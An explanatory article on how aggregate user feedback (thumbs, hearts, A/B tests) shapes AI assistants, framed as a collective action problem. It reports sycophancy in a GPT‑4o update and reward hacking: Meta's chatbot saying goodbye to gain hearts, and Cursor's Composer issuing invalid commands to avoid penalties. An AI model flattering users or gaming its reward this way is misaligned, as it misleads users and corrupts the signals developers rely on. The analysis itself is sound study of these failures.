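# Collective action problems in shaping AI systems through aggregate user feedback

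## What is a collective action problem in user feedback?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn partly from their users' reactions. Suppose someone asks an assistant for an opinion on a business plan that has a flaw. The assistant replies that the idea is bold and well thought out, and the person, pleased, presses the thumbs-up button. That click has almost no effect by itself, but the developer records it along with millions of other people's clicks on similar answers. If the developer trains the next version on them, that version will probably praise more plans, including flawed ones, for everybody. This affects the users who wanted to hear about the flaws, and perhaps the person who clicked, who may later ask about a plan with real money at stake.

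Everyone in this story acted reasonably, and the click was an honest report of a pleasant moment. Social scientists call it a collective action problem when individually reasonable choices add up to a result that the choosers themselves would reject. They developed the theory by studying labour unions, fisheries and tax systems. Much of it also applies to feedback, though some needs adjusting.

### How an assistant learns from reactions

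Training starts from a base model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company produces the models in ChatGPT by fine-tuning a base model on examples of ideal answers, written by people or existing models, and then applying reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals rates the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

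People cannot read and score every answer that a model writes during training, so developers commonly train a second model to stand in for them. This is a reward model: it predicts which answers people will approve of. In the textbook version, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and its training fits the scores so that the formula

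P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

matches the choices people made. With equal scores the chances are even. A lead of one point means that people should pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards answers with high scores, and the whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A reward model can also predict a single reaction instead of a choice between two answers. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), for instance, researchers at Meta trained one to predict whether a user would respond to a message with a "love" emoji.

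In all these versions, training uses predicted approval as a stand-in for what serves the user. Where the two differ, the assistant drifts towards approval.

A feedback signal is any recorded user reaction that a developer uses to judge a model's answers. Signals can be explicit, like a rating or a choice between two answers, or implicit, like continuing the conversation. They can also influence a developer's decisions without being used in training. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test that gives the candidate model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those of other users. Because the test includes usage patterns, people who never give explicit feedback can still influence which model is released.

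Users are one influence among several, however. Developers also pay annotators to write and compare answers, use other models as automated graders, and write rules. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company starts from the principles in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down data when teaching models to apply them. A click is a little like a vote, but the developer decides how much it counts and need not publish that weight. The developer can also give clicks too much weight. OpenAI believes that a new reward signal based on thumbs data helped make GPT‑4o sycophantic (inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice) in an update that it withdrew in April 2025.

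### The vocabulary

*The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a collective action problem strictly. In such a problem, everyone in a group would be better off if all of them did something than if none did, but conflicts between what they take to be their own interests threaten to leave them all worse off. The entry distinguishes this from coordination problems. Two people who fail to meet because each went to a different cathedral lack information, but their interests don't conflict. Other writers use the phrase more broadly, for any situation in which each person, acting on their own reasons, leaves the group worse off than an available alternative would. The broad sense suits user feedback better, because some of its problems involve no conflict of interest.

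A public good is something everyone benefits from whether or not they contributed to it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson defines a good as public for a group if, once one member consumes it, the others cannot feasibly be kept from it. His example is a parade, which is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route but a private one for people who must buy a seat in the stands. An assistant's candour is likewise a public good for people with an account. The company can shut out everyone else, but better default behaviour reaches all account holders, whether they rate responses carefully or never rate them. Worse default behaviour also reaches them all, and they can avoid it only by changing settings or switching to another product.

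Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving the work of providing it to others. The reasoning seems sound to each user: if enough other people rate answers carefully, the model will be good whatever I do, and if they don't, my careful ratings won't make it good, so I may as well skip the effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when everybody reasons like this, the good is never provided, and the result is a free rider problem without any free riding.

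An externality is an effect of a person's choice on others that the person has no incentive to take into account. Norms are the social rules that mark out what is "appropriate, allowed, required, or forbidden" (Setman and Kelly, 2020). They are mostly informal and can cover how an assistant should answer as well as how close to stand to a stranger.

### Why large groups do worse

Olson argued that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless the group is small, or something compels or separately rewards its members. This contradicted a common assumption in the political science of his day, that people with a shared interest will act on it together.

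Olson's model case is a competitive market. All the firms in an industry want a higher price, and they could have it if they all produced less. But a firm that cuts its output alone sells less while the price falls just as far, so every firm expands and every firm earns less. Strong feeling does not remove the difficulty either. Patriotism is among the most powerful shared sentiments, but Olson observes that no major modern state has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

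The core of the argument fits in one inequality. Let C be the cost of providing the good, V_g its value to the whole group, and F_i the fraction of that value that goes to member i. The member gains by paying for the good alone only if

F_i > C / V_g

Some small groups have a member who passes this test. Olson calls these groups privileged, because somebody will probably provide the good. In a very large group, nobody passes, and nobody notices whether any one person has contributed. Olson calls these groups latent. They act only when there are selective incentives, which are punishments or rewards for individuals based on whether they contributed. As a group grows, a few members are also less likely to gain enough to provide the good themselves, and organising takes more resources.

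OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, which shows how large the group can get. To see how a group that size affects the inequality, suppose that a more candid assistant is worth one cent a year to each user, and that getting it takes a million careful ratings, each taking a minute of time worth $20 an hour. The ratings would cost about $333,000, and the users would gain $12 million a year, about 36 times as much. Yet each rater would give up 33 cents' worth of time to get back one cent at most, and would get that cent anyway if others did the rating. For anyone to provide the good alone, F_i would have to exceed 1/36, but it is less than one in a billion.

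The political scientist Ostrom notes in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, it is too strong. Ostrom's own research documents groups that, under certain conditions, manage shared resources without state control or private ownership. In *Paradox of Group Size*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver objects to the group-size thesis because larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. She adds that when theory and empirical research conflict, the theory is usually at fault. User feedback gives her some support, since ChatGPT's users have pressed the feedback buttons often enough to give OpenAI data to train on.

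But pressing a button takes about a second. Olson's argument applies when contributing takes more effort than it is worth to the contributor, which is far more likely for a considered judgement (checking the business plan before rating the reply) than for a quick thumbs up or down. It is therefore unsurprising that feedback is plentiful and that much of it seems hasty. Group size also matters in a way that Oliver's point does not cover. If a developer averages reactions, a bigger crowd supplies more data, but it also takes more people to shift the average.

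### Three ways it can go wrong

The simplest form of the problem is that users put in too little effort. Careful ratings are a public good that takes time to produce, so users supply fewer of them than they would all like. This can happen even when everyone wants the same assistant.

A user who enjoys flattery and truthfully says so has not shirked anything, but as a side effect, their click nudges the model towards flattering others too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1916 passage by the economist Vilfredo Pareto that describes such cases well. Everyone would benefit if all refrained from some act, but if only one person does it anyway, the community loses very little and that person gains far more than their own share of the loss. The gain can be as slight as the satisfaction of acknowledging a kind reply, since the user's share of the harm is even smaller.

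In *Two (Lay) Dogmas on Externalities* (2024), the philosopher Vaughn Baltzly argues that it is a mistake to conflate public goods with externalities. The two are easy to confuse in user feedback, since a person who ignores how careful rating benefits others is also ignoring an effect on others. Confusing them would lead to bad advice. Urging people to rate more often and more conscientiously helps when they put too little effort into rating, but it makes things worse when truthful reports of momentary pleasure are pushing the model in the wrong direction.

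The third structure is coordination, in which several outcomes are stable and nobody can move the group from one to another alone. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* uses the common example of driving. Either side of the road works, but once a side is settled, nobody is tempted to drive on the other. Similarly, users might grow used to assistants that open with a compliment. A blunt answer would then seem rude, people would mark it down, the next model would compliment them again, and the expectation would persist. If they had all grown used to plain answers instead, that expectation might have been just as stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes norms as equilibria that rest on self-fulfilling expectations, and adds that some persist even though they are inefficient and even widely unpopular. A user who dislikes the compliments can mark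 them down, but the model will not change as long as other users keep rewarding them.

In some coordination problems, everyone wants a common arrangement but people disagree about which one. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes. Users who must share one default tone are in roughly this position when some prefer it warm and others brisk.

### When feedback becomes a collective action problem

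Plenty of feedback causes no such trouble, even when the resulting model is poor. Three conditions have to hold together.

User feedback creates a collective action problem only when users share a model. If a thumbs-up changed only the answers given to the person who clicked it, that person's taste for flattery would affect no one else. Assistants already work partly this way, since they can remember things about a user, and OpenAI promised more personalisation after withdrawing the GPT‑4o update. The more of an assistant's behaviour each user controls, the less of it is shaped collectively, but users still share the underlying model and its default manner.

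Users must also prefer some other result that is available. This is the hardest condition to establish. A model that flatters may be bad for people and still be what they want on reflection, in which case any objection to it must rest on something other than collective action. Or the harm may fall on people other than those whose clicks caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of climate change that if those who burn the fuel are not the ones who suffer, there is strictly no collective action problem at the level of individuals, and it calls the situation "worse than that". Similarly, if contented users train an assistant that misleads vulnerable ones, the contented users have lost nothing that they could recover by an agreement among themselves. Clicks alone are not enough to tell these cases apart, because a thumbs-up records approval of one answer, not which model a person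 would choose for everybody.

A collective action problem also requires that no user can bring about the better result alone. That seems safe to assume of ordinary users, although it depends on how the developer collects and weighs the data. The developer, however, can hire annotators, give less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or hold back a release. It gains enough from a good model to pay for these measures itself, rather like the largest member in one of Olson's small groups. After the GPT‑4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that interpreting user feedback correctly was ultimately its own responsibility.

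## How does a click change a model?

Developers rarely publish how they train models on user feedback, but Meta has done so twice. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta's researchers turned a heart emoji into a training reward and then tested the resulting models on the public. It gives figures for almost every step between a user's click on the emoji and the change in the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its answers.

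### Choosing a signal

In the Meta AI chatbot, users can press and hold a message they like and pick a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. The researchers could also have used thumbs up and thumbs down, whether people kept talking, the mood of their next message, or whether they came back the next day. They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to lasting satisfaction.

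To check that connection, they tested whether new users' first-day reactions predicted who would still be active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For thumbs up the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down 7% lower. This is fairly weak evidence for using hearts as a measure of satisfaction. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so a ten-point difference separates the typical user from someone who puts a heart on every tenth message. People who already enjoyed the product may also have been more likely both to press hearts and to stay.

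The heart is an explicit signal in the sense used here, because the user presses it to express approval, although Meta's researchers call it implicit. Explicit signals are easier to interpret, but few people give them. Implicit signals come from everyone who uses the product but are ambiguous. Someone who sends another message may be enjoying the conversation or asking again because the first answer was wrong.

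Even when feedback is explicit, users who give none still affect the training data. Meta labelled each message 1 if it had received a Love and 0 if it had not. A user who liked an answer but closed the app without reacting therefore gave it the same label as a user who found it useless.

### Predicting the heart

About one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a reward model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The researchers therefore built a training set of one million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, or 100,000 examples. Collecting that many hearts at the normal rate takes about 100 million messages. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer and the label.

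On these examples they trained a small version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, to output p, the probability that an answer gets a heart. Training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the label. If an answer did get a heart, a prediction of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.3, so the model learns to raise p wherever the text resembles messages that people have loved.

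This differs from the standard method, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt. A heart could mean that the person liked the answer, liked the whole conversation or was just in a good mood. The researchers tested how much the missing comparison matters by splitting up the pairs in a public dataset and keeping one answer from each. A reward model trained on the single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs. This suggests that training on single answers loses little accuracy, but the labels in that dataset came from deliberate comparisons, unlike hearts.

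The finished reward model predicted hearts well. Given one message that received a heart and one that didn't, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested those versions on users. The researchers suggest using it to block releases that would lower the Love rate, so hearts would influence even models that weren't trained on them.

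But it was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and it gave lower scores to justified refusals because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the data made little difference, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to handle the problem.

### Mixing the rewards

Three reward models guided the training. Besides the one for hearts, a helpfulness model was trained on expert annotators' choices between answers, and a safety model penalised harmful answers. The researchers trained three chatbots, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Even at the highest setting, hearts made up less than a quarter of the total weight of 1.3.

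Training began from a larger Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, a reward model scored them, and an update made answers like the best one more likely. A penalty limited how far the model could move from its starting point. Training ran for about 10,000 steps. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, which affected the results.

Meta then assigned users at random to the three chatbots, with at least a million prompts for each.

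| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version raised the number of hearts from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages, but it changed the manner of all the messages to do so. The 28% increase is too large to be chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain because its 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1% to about 19%. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, which one person's prompts are not, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

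The researchers report losses in helpfulness of about 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between reward scores are meaningful. Under the formula for paired comparisons, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. That loss is modest on any one answer, but it applies to all users.

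The answers changed mostly in tone. They became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users had also given most of the hearts in the training data. Training put the tone these users had rewarded into a model that other people use for other things.

### Why the model learned to say goodbye

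People often close a conversation by pressing the heart on the chatbot's last message, much as they might with a friend. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

The reward model learned this pattern, which was accurate for past conversations. But farewells mostly came at the end of conversations that had already gone well, and had done little to improve them. Once the chatbot trained on the reward model's predictions, it could produce the farewell without the good conversation. Of four possible answers, the one that wished the user a wonderful day would tend to score a little higher, and the next update made such answers more common.

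When one user greeted a Love-trained chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, presumably because a question keeps a conversation open.

Engineers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Users had given no false feedback, and none of them had asked for more farewells. The researchers expect that the helpfulness model would have penalized goodbyes except at the natural end of a conversation. But it scored a separate set of prompts, so nothing offset the reward for farewells on the Love prompts. The researchers suggest counting the Love score only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, but they didn't try this and instead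 kept the weight on Love low.

### What Meta tried next

Meta's second account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind a different product, which lets users create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's stated aim was to increase engagement, which it measured in week-long A/B tests. "Breadth" was how regularly users engaged with the product, and "depth" was how much those who engaged used it. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch improved on the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

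Much of the traffic never reached training. Meta filtered it for safety and privacy, removed near-duplicate prompts, and limited any one character to 3% of the conversations. Trained annotators then compared answers, and their choices were the main source of reward.

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict five user signals: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, gave a "love", gave a thumbs up, gave a thumbs down, or wrote a comment. Although predictions of continuing and of thumbs up agreed well with the annotators' preferences, the team concluded that user signals were unsuitable as a direct reward because of four biases.

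- **Delayed feedback.** People rarely give a thumbs up to a clarifying question and save it for the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on thumbs therefore comes to favour long answers over asking what the user meant.
- **Ending bias.** Thumbs up, like hearts, cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks, flattery and good wishes are common.
- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive and negative reactions depends on the activity. It differs between romantic role-play and image generation, for example, so a reward model can predict the reaction by recognising the activity, without assessing the answer.
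- **Confounding context.** Someone who was already in a good mood three messages ago is likely to react well to the next answer, whatever it contains. The reward models gave too much weight to those earlier turns.

The report doesn't give the sizes of these biases, so it is hard to know which did the most damage. The earlier experiment with hearts does at least provide independent evidence for the ending bias.

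Version 12 also influenced the decision. Before a release, the team measured how often its reward model preferred the new version's answers to the old version's. On conversations from the public, version 12 won 70.7% of these comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65%. On conversations from internal testers, it won only 43.7%. When version 12 went to users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The reward model had learned what people liked from certain kinds of answers, and training had pushed version 12 toward other kinds, which the reward model overrated. The team has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

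Emoji use also jumped in versions 11 and 12. This alone doesn't explain the failure, because version 11 was one of the most successful versions, with an 18.2% gain in depth. The reward was also not the only source of the emojis. When the team hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number in each answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was imitating the style of earlier messages in the conversation. So a habit can grow without being rewarded if it keeps appearing in the model's own past answers.

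In the end, Meta used the predictions of whether users would continue the chat or give a thumbs up only to help select training examples. In this method, called rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to a prompt, and reward models rank them using both user signals and annotators' preferences. The best answer enters the training set if its score is high enough, and the chatbot then learns to imitate it.

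Selection still carries a bias, but gives it fewer chances to compound than reinforcement learning does. Selection chooses among answers that existing models have already written, and it ends when the dataset is complete. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers after each update and receives new scores, so a slight preference for farewells can build on itself for thousands of steps.

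Nie and colleagues, however, attribute version 12's failure to overfitting the reward model, whose main component came from annotators, so the failure doesn't prove that user signals were to blame. They still cite it as a reason for caution with user signals, and say that how to use these signals well in reinforcement learning is an open question.

### Updating within hours

Meta's process took weeks or months to turn a reaction into a new version of the model, but in code completion this can take less than two hours. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains that the feature handles over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trains the model directly on what users accept and reject, with no reward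 model in between.

They illustrate the reward with a simplified example. Suppose that Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward stays silent below that point. The model acts with some randomness. Each update makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward it earned, or less likely if the reward was negative.

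The method needs fresh data because it only works if users are reacting to the model being updated. Cursor therefore sends a new version to users, collects their decisions, and is ready for the next training step in one and a half to two hours. Meta also got better results from fresh data, with depth 10.6% higher when it trained the same character model on prompts from recent traffic instead of older traffic.

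Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The gain came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

Rejection can be as ambiguous as silence in a chat. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's loop that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user has not pressed Tab within ten seconds. The system can therefore record negative feedback when a programmer has only stopped to think or answered the phone.

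In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for regressions. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

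Reward hacking appeared here too. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer could avoid a bad score by issuing one on tasks where it was likely to fail. Training made such commands more common until Cursor began to count them as failures. Later, Composer asked more and more clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Meta's thumbs had almost the opposite effect, discouraging clarifying questions. Whether a model learns to ask questions depends a good deal on scoring details that users never see.

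Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking a greater risk but also easier to detect, because people trying to get work done notice when the model fails. This is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't. Even so, Cursor's own monitoring, rather than its users, caught the clarifying questions. Users find it harder to recognise a flattering answer or a cheerful goodbye as a failure, and some will press the heart button.

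### Whose chats and ratings developers use

The main developers' terms determine whose reactions can enter training. Their defaults differ, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make an exception for feedback.

ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro accounts share conversations for training unless the user turns off the setting "Improve the model for everyone". But according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, if someone who has opted out then gives a thumbs up or thumbs down, the company may train on the entire conversation. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or its API, through which other companies build on its models, unless the customer opts in, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

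In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic let users of its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether it may train on their data, which it keeps for five years if they agree. Feedback is an exception. When a user clicks thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity and may then use the conversation for training (*Is my data used for model training?*). Anthropic may also train on commercial customers' chats if they send feedback.

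Google trains on chats from adults' personal Gemini accounts by default, according to the anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026). Switching this off exempts later chats, except for any feedback the user submits. Until recently, it also meant giving up one's chat history. In November 2026, Google announced separate settings for history and training. These would reach users over the following weeks, according to McNeal's *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (2026). Microsoft's Copilot also has an opt-out, according to Business Today's *Can people at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft read your AI chats?* *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists Grok and Meta AI among the other products that collect conversations to improve their answers.

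Someone who has opted out for privacy, and later clicks thumbs-up on a helpful answer about their health, may therefore have given the developer the whole conversation along with the rating. These terms only cover what a developer may do, though, not how many conversations go into training.

They also mean that the people who train a model are a different group from the people who use it. Companies that pay for business accounts contribute little by default but may get models shaped by consumers' reactions. Opting out of training may not end a user's influence, though, since neither of OpenAI's two help articles describes a way to leave its A/B tests.

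## How much can one user change?

The effect of one user's rating depends less on how many people use an assistant than on how many of them have rated similar answers. It also depends on how the developer uses the ratings, which can gradually adjust a model or inform a single decision about whether to release it. Simple mathematical models of both cases give a rough estimate of one user's influence, and experiments from 2025 show cases where it is not negligible.

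### Common and rare questions

The formula that converts the difference between two reward scores into a probability of preference comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model works for any competitors that meet in pairs, including sports teams.

The model also works in reverse, from votes to scores. If people have voted on two answers to the same question, the gap that fits their votes best is

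r_A − r_B = ln(votes for A / votes for B)

The fraction in brackets is the odds in favour of A. If 6,000 of 10,000 people prefer A, the odds are 6,000/4,000, or 1.5, and the gap is about 0.41.

Reinforcement learning then turns the gap into behaviour, and a number called β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the assistant's starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show what the ideal compromise looks like. It multiplies the assistant's original odds of writing A instead of B by

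e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

The default β of 0.1 raises the voters' odds to the tenth power, so 1.5 becomes about 58. An assistant that used to write A and B equally often would now write A 98% of the time, even though 40% of the voters preferred B.

If one person who voted for B had voted for A instead, A would have 6,001 votes rather than 6,000, and the assistant's odds of writing A would rise by about 0.4%, too little for anyone to notice. With only 20 voters, the same switch would turn 12 votes for A into 13, making the odds about 8.5 times as high and reducing B from 1.7% of answers to 0.2%. The difference is easier to see when opinion is evenly divided. One switched vote among 10,000 then raises A from 50% of answers to 50.1%, while one among 20 raises it to 88%.

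Adding a vote does less than switching one, because a switch also takes a vote away from the other side. An extra vote for A raises the odds by 0.17% in the large group and multiplies them by 2.2 in the small one.

For large groups there is a handy approximation. If n people vote and a share s of them prefer A, one switched vote changes the logarithm of the assistant's odds by about

1 / (β · n · s · (1 − s))

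So one user's influence shrinks in proportion to the number of votes on the question. The developer can also reduce that influence by raising β. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.5 when training models to summarise posts, and at that setting a change from 12 to 13 votes multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 8.5. Giving the users' score a small weight beside other rewards, as Meta did with hearts, has a similar effect.

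### What a real reward model does with the vote

These calculations treat every question as a separate election and assume that training reaches the ideal compromise exactly. They also fail when very few people vote. If only one person has compared two answers, the best-fitting gap between them is infinite, which implies that the assistant should never write the losing answer again.

Real reward models don't behave like this, because a neural network computes every score from the text, using the same weights for all questions, instead of keeping a separate score for each answer. Training fits those weights to all the votes at once. Suppose someone asks how to re-cane a chair and prefers the longer of two answers. If thousands of votes on other repair questions favoured short answers, the network will probably still score short answers higher for chairs. A vote on a rare question is therefore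 much weaker than the factor of 8.5 suggests. But the same vote will also very slightly raise the scores of long answers to other questions, including those from people who will never ask about chairs.

A vote changes the network more when the reward model gave it a low probability. During training, each comparison changes the network's parameters in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite choice. If the model gave A a 98% probability, a vote for A is scaled by 0.02 and a vote for B by 0.98, which is 49 times as much. The same rule holds in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method introduced by Rafailov and colleagues that trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A vote that contradicts the model's prediction therefore counts for more than one that matches it, whether it gives the developer new information or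 the user pressed the wrong button.

Developers can estimate how much a particular vote matters without relying on toy formulas. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a statistical technique to estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. The researchers used it to detect biased labellers. The technique requires a lot of computation for large models trained on many comparisons, so they also had to find ways to make it more efficient.

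### When the developer makes a yes-or-no decision

Release decisions work differently because they depend on whether a test result meets a threshold. Suppose a developer shows two versions of an assistant to n people and releases the new one if most of them prefer it. A person's vote then changes the outcome only if everyone else splits evenly.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, work out how often this happens when people vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way. With five voters, the other four can vote in 16 different ways, of which six are ties, so the fifth voter is decisive 37.5% of the time. For large groups the chance is about

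√(2 / (πn))

For a million voters, the chance is about 1 in 1,250, which is surprisingly high. It falls only with the square root of the group's size, so in a group 100 times as large, each member's chance is a tenth as high.

But the formula applies only when the electorate is perfectly balanced. If each of the million people has a 51% chance of preferring the new version, the probability of a tie drops to roughly 1 in 10^90. Chance variations between independent voters almost cancel out in a group that large, so the new version's share will nearly always be within 0.2 percentage points of 51%, too far from the 50% needed for a tie.

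It would be odd if one user's influence changed drastically when the share of users who prefer the new version moved from 50% to 51%. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Casting the decisive vote* that this result comes from assuming we know exactly how voters lean. Before a test, nobody knows what share of users will prefer the new version. If every result from 40% to 60% is equally likely in a test with a million users, the new version could receive any of about 200,000 different totals, and only one of them is a tie. The chance of being decisive is then about 1 in 200,000.

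Ord also derives a minimum that requires much less guesswork. Let p be the probability that the less favoured version wins. Its possible winning totals number about n/2, so they have an average probability of p divided by n/2. If the distribution of results has a single peak, probabilities on at least one side of the centre never fall as the result gets closer to a tie. The tie must then be at least as likely as the average result on that side, and its probability is at least

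2p / n

With a million voters and a 10% chance of an upset, each voter has at least a 1 in 5 million chance of deciding the outcome.

Estimates for elections are also of this order. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state polls to calculate that an average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote mattered most. According to Ord, one more vote in a single province would have decided control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria in 1985, even though about 2.5 million people voted.

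So a sensible estimate of one user's chance of changing the outcome of a contested release is about 1 in n. In gradual training, a user is certain to make a change, but only one of about 1/n. Whether either is a good reason to take trouble over a rating depends on how much the change is worth and to how many people.

Developers base release decisions on several measurements and their own judgement rather than a majority vote, so there may be no exact line for one vote to cross. One vote still has about the same influence overall. Ord makes the same point about elections with recounts, where a single vote slightly improves a candidate's chances across a wide range of close results instead of settling one exact tie. The influence disappears only if the developer would have made the same decision whatever the test showed.

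Only users in a test affect its result, so each one's influence depends on how many people are in the test. If a developer tests a new version on 1% of its users, each tester has about 100 times the influence they would have if everyone took part. But each user has only a 1% chance of being picked, so before the testers are chosen, a user's expected influence is still about one in the total number of users.

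### Some clicks count more than others

The discussion so far assumes that every reaction has the same weight, but weights can differ greatly, as they did in Meta's training data for the Love reaction. Meta raised the share of loved messages from 0.1% in ordinary use to 10%, which reduced the share of unmarked messages from 99.9% to 90%. A loved message was therefore about 111 times as likely as an unmarked one to enter the training set.

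Discarding most of the unmarked messages raises the predicted chance of a heart roughly equally for all answers, and training depends on the differences between answers, so this did not make a heart 111 times as powerful. A heart already had much more influence than an unmarked message, because hearts are rare. Take a style of answer that has received 10 hearts in 10,000 messages. If one more of those messages gets a heart, the odds of a heart for that style rise by 10%, whereas one more unmarked message in that style lowers them by only 0.01%.

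The few users who press the heart button largely determine what the reward model learns to distinguish. A user who gives ten hearts a day has a small but real influence, while one who never reacts has almost none unless the developer also trains on a signal that silent users produce.

Developers could limit such inequalities by capping how much data they take from any one user, much as Meta capped the share of each AI character.

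### Two votes out of 57,477

The clearest public evidence on individual votes comes from leaderboards that rank chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two chatbots and votes for one or declares a tie. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to give each chatbot a score, then ranks the chatbots by score. Because AI companies use these rankings to evaluate and design their models, the votes can affect people who have never visited the site.

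In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes they would have to delete to change the order of the top-ranked models. Testing every combination of votes was infeasible, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the votes that contributed most, and recalculated the scores in full. This method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order, but the recalculation confirms each change it finds.

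In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, deleting two swapped the first- and second-place models, both versions of GPT-4. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five. Other rankings were harder to change, though most still depended on a small share of their data.

| Ranking | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
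| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web design) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
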